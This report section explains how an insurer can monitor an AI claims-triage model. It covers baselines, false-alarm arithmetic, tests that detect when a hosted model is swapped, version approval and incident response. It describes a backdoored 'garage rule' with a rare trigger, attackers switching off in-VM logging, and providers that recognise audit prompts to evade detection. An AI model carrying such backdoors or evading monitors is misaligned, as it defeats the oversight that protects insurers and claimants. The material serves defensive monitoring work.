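| Identity of the model | Someone has changed or replaced it | Direct check by hash | Indirect evidence from its answers |

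A sealed package on the insurer's own servers falls between the two columns because the insurer can watch the package's network traffic and perhaps its system calls, but not its activations.

Before admission, the insurer traced system calls to find malicious code in the model's files. Tracing them after deployment can show that an attacker has taken over the program that runs the model. Zeng and colleagues advise companies that run AI agents to log commands, file changes and network calls, and to watch for changes to the weights.

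### Setting a baseline

A baseline is a record of how a system behaves when it works properly. The insurer could collect one during a trial month in which the model labels every claim but adjusters still make the decisions. It then has to decide how large a departure from the baseline should raise an alert.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, queried 189 endpoints (the addresses at which providers serve models) every hour. Each time, they compared the latest 24 responses with the previous 24. They reported a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also exceeded a fixed minimum. The first condition prevents constant alerts on endpoints that always fluctuate, and the second prevents alerts about tiny shifts on very steady ones.

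The choice of what to count matters as much as the threshold. Suppose the triage model normally labels 4,000 of 10,000 daily claims "pay without review". Even if claims were independent, that total would vary by about √(10,000 × 0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 49 from day to day. The repair garage's three false labels would be too few to detect against that variation.

A separate count for each garage would expose them. If 40% of claims normally get this label, the chance that 15 in a row do is 0.4^15, or about one in 930,000. If 2,000 garages each submit 15 claims, the chance of any false alert is about 0.2%. The insurer would catch the garage after five days. Without payment limits, it would have lost €60,000 by then. The insurer would need different baselines for different kinds of work, because a garage that only replaces windscreens may legitimately have nearly all its claims paid without review.

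### Why eight labels help

The triage model has only eight acceptable outputs, so any other output is an error. It also never needs to connect to the internet, so any attempt to do so should trigger an alert. Abnormal output is harder to define for a general chatbot, because it can give countless acceptable answers.

A narrow task also allows a direct check for the garage rule. Whenever the model returns "pay without review", the gateway could resubmit the claim with the garage's name replaced by a neutral one. If the label changed, the gateway would hold the payment for an adjuster. At one second per claim, rechecking 4,000 claims a day would take about 67 minutes. The check could catch a garage that opened after the insurer tested the model, even on that garage's first claim.

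The check would miss a trigger that remains after the replacement, such as an unusual description of the damage. A clean model may also change some labels for no good reason. If it did so for 1% of these claims, adjusters would have 40 extra claims a day to examine.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

A monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless calls sounds accurate. On a large service that handles one million model calls a day, it produces

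1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000

false alerts daily. At five minutes each, staff would spend 83 hours a day on them, which is work for about 11 people. If ten of the million calls were harmful and the monitor caught nine, fewer than 1% of the alerts would be real.

A second check on the flagged calls can remove most of the false alerts. Suppose it flags 90% of the harmful calls that reach it and 1% of the harmless ones. The 1,000 false alerts fall to ten and the nine real ones to about eight, so almost half of the remaining alerts are real. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. If both tend to flag long claims, the second will remove few of the first one's false alerts.

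The insurer's own volume of 10,000 claims a day is easier to manage, because the same 0.1% false-alert rate produces only ten false alerts, or about 50 minutes of work. The insurer should still decide in advance which alerts need a person and which should stop the system automatically. An attempted internet connection from the partition should trigger an automatic stop. OpenAI's tests, by contrast, continued after the June alert that preceded the Hugging Face breach.

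### Has the hosted model changed?

On its own cluster, the insurer can compare the hash of the model's files with the approved hash every time the server starts. With a hosted model, it has to infer changes from the answers, because a contract that requires notice of changes doesn't help if the provider hasn't noticed them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites faults in Anthropic's infrastructure that degraded Claude's answers in 2025. The faults went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to one model. Some providers also have a financial reason to substitute a cheaper model.

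Asking a model what it is does not reliably establish which model is running. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that models could often name their family but gave correct technical details, such as their size or compression, less than 5% of the time. A provider can also instruct a model to give a false name.

**Comparing samples of answers.** Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated the problem as a standard statistical one. The customer collects answers to the same prompts from the endpoint and from a trusted copy of the model. The null hypothesis is that both sets come from the same distribution. The test measures the distance between them as

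average similarity within set P + average similarity within set Q − 2 × average similarity between P and Q.

Gao and colleagues measured similarity by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token or character. For a single label, the count is 1 if the labels match and 0 if they don't. Suppose that on a borderline claim, the trusted model splits evenly between two labels, while the endpoint picks one 90% of the time and the other 10%. Two answers from the trusted model then match 50% of the time, two from the endpoint match 82% of the time, and one from each match 50% of the time. The distance is 0.5 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32. For identical models, it would be zero on average.

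The customer can check whether a measured distance could be due to chance by shuffling the answers between the two sets many times and recalculating the distance each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the original. With about ten answers per prompt, the test's median power, or the share of trials in which it detected the change, was 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than $1 per audit, and found that 11 differed from the published weights.

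Cai and colleagues found weaknesses in this approach about six months later. The test often missed compression in smaller models, and it was less likely to detect a substitute model when a provider sent it only some of the requests. A provider could also recognise known test prompts and use the genuine model only for those.

Checks for model changes have to be cheap because they must be repeated. The 2025 study of 189 endpoints used log probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each possible next token. One token of output was enough to detect very small changes to the weights. The researchers found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. However, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway to hosted models, returned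 the log probabilities this method needs.

The 2026 method needs only the model's answers. It searches for inputs on which the model is almost exactly balanced between two next tokens, even at the setting that should make its output most predictable. A small change to the weights can upset that balance, so the model stops giving one of the answers. For the insurer, such an input might be a claim on which the model alternates between "pay without review" and "send to an adjuster".

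Such a test is cheap because it uses few samples, but this also makes it unreliable. If two answers are equally likely, three samples will all match a quarter of the time (2 × 0.5³), so a single input would often cause a false alarm. Chauvin and colleagues therefore combined up to five inputs and counted only shifts that lasted at least four days. They found eight such shifts across 53 endpoints in 23 days. One matched a provider's public notice that it had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different model. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per endpoint a year.

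**Comparing choices from a fixed list.** In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use questions that resemble the triage task. They repeatedly ask a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, because models have different preferences even when told to choose at random. An audit uses five questions and 250 requests. It cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models they priced.

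Each question gives a p-value, p₁ to p₅. With equal weights, the method they use to combine them calculates

T = (1/5) Σ tan(π(0.5 − pⱼ)),

and converts T into one overall p-value. If four questions show nothing (p = 0.5) and the fifth gives p = 0.001, T is about 64 and the overall p-value about 0.005. One revealing question can therefore be enough.

The usual 5% threshold is too loose for daily testing, since it would produce about 18 false alarms a year. A threshold of 0.1% would produce one roughly every three years. Miao and colleagues found that a changed setting can trigger an alert even when the model is the same, and their test cannot identify the cause. The insurer should retest the service whether the model or a setting changed, but an alert does not prove that the provider cheated.

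*KBF* (2026), which tests the limits of models' knowledge, stresses that false alarms can implicate honest resellers. It detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a provider money and wrongly flagged none of the 16 genuine endpoints. Because so few genuine endpoints were tested, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 17%.

**Finding occasional substitution.** A provider might use a cheaper model for only one request in ten. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that the advertised model would have been unlikely to write. For each answer it computes

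z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²),

where sₜ measures how improbable the token at position t was, Hₜ is the average value expected there, and σₜ² is the variance. Honest providers use different settings, which tend to shift all the scores together. The method therefore first adjusts for one common shift, then counts the answers whose z is still above 3.

With 200 requests, *API-TAIL* wrongly flagged each of 26 honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. It detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. Adapted versions of two older tests never detected it in the settings where they were compared. In one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, *API-TAIL* never detected 10% substitution and detected 25% substitution only 7% of the time. It also requires the advertised model's weights, which a customer of a proprietary triage service does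 not have.

If a provider cooperates, a customer with a trusted copy of the model can run a stricter check. *DiFR* (2025) explains that using the same random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices, makes the expected output almost fully predictable.

On the day an insurer approves a hosted triage model, it is practical to save the model's answers to several hundred borderline claims and to altered versions of them. The insurer can later mix the altered claims into ordinary traffic, so that the provider cannot easily recognise them, and compare the new answers with the saved ones. This would reveal changes since approval, but not whether the approved model was the one the provider advertised.

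### Approving a new version

Each new version needs its own approval, and the amount of new testing should depend on what changed.

| Change | What the insurer should do before relying on it |
|---|---|
| New weights or an adapter on its own cluster | Repeat the full admission process, including scans for hidden behaviour, and compare the weights with the old version |
| New chat template or settings | Review the change and repeat the accuracy and name-replacement tests |
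| New serving software or graphics driver | Check the partition again, repeat a sample of claims, and renew the baseline for system calls |
| New version of a hosted model | Repeat all tests that need only queries, and ask the provider what changed |
| Suspected unannounced change | Treat the service as unapproved, send its claims to adjusters, and ask the provider for an explanation |

Running the old and new versions on the same claims saves time. If the versions disagree on 200 of 10,000 claims, adjusters can review those 200 in under seven hours at two minutes each. They should also check a sample of the claims where the versions agree, since both could be wrong.

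The insurer should set the new baseline only after approval. If monitoring software updates the baseline automatically, a gradual rise in false labels can become part of it.

### What monitoring misses

A backdoor with a rare trigger may cause harm the first time anyone uses the trigger. In one model that Zeng and colleagues altered, the backdoor worked in at least 98.8% of the test runs with the trigger and never appeared in the harmless runs. Months of normal outputs would not have revealed it. Monitoring the model's activations might catch the first use, but it would have to work quickly enough to stop the resulting action.

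System logs also cannot show that a normal-looking answer is harmful. If the model wrongly answers "pay without review", the logs contain the same entries as when that answer is correct. Finding the error requires checking whether the payment needed review.

Logs are useful as evidence only if the model and its serving program cannot alter them. An attacker who takes over the virtual machine can switch off a recorder running inside it. The insurer should therefore record network traffic on the host and labels at the gateway, then send copies to a separate machine where neither the model nor its serving program can delete them. Those copies contain customers' details, so they need access limits and a deletion date.

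More capable systems pose a wider problem. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

### Responding to an alert

If the name-replacement check exposes the garage rule, the gateway should stop sending claims to the model, and the payment program should hold every unpaid claim that the model labelled "pay without review". Staff should also revoke the credentials that the model's server uses or, for a hosted model, cancel the insurer's access key. The people on duty need authority to do this without waiting for a manager, since a mistaken shutoff would delay claims by only a few hours.

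**Preserving records.** Staff should copy the virtual machine's memory and disk before they restart or erase it, because a restart destroys evidence of a running attack. They also need the exact model files, the settings and the logs, with hashes that show nobody has altered them. The gateway's log should record which model version labelled each claim. If the faulty version ran for 30 days, it may have labelled 120,000 claims "pay without review", and the insurer can start by reviewing those that name the garage. A customer of a hosted model has to ask the provider at once to preserve its records.

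Rolling back to the previous version helps only if that version lacks the fault. The insurer should first test the old model with the same test that exposed the garage rule, since both versions may have inherited the rule from the same base model. Matsuoka warns that replacing only the model can leave a harmful instruction in an agent's memory, add-ons or configuration, and that an ordinary backup may restore it. The insurer should rebuild the server from approved files. Backups and recovery tools should use accounts that the model's server cannot reach, or an attacker could damage them too. The insurer can roll back a hosted model only if the provider still offers the old version.

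If an insurer switches off a model that sorts 10,000 claims a day, sorting them by hand at two minutes each would take 333 hours, or about 44 people. With 15 available adjusters, it could sort about 3,400, and the backlog would grow by 6,600 claims a day. The insurer could reduce the backlog by using simple written rules to put urgent claims first and sort the most routine ones, or by keeping a second approved model built on an unrelated base model. Staff should practise switching to the replacement on an ordinary working day, when they can turn the original model back on if it fails.
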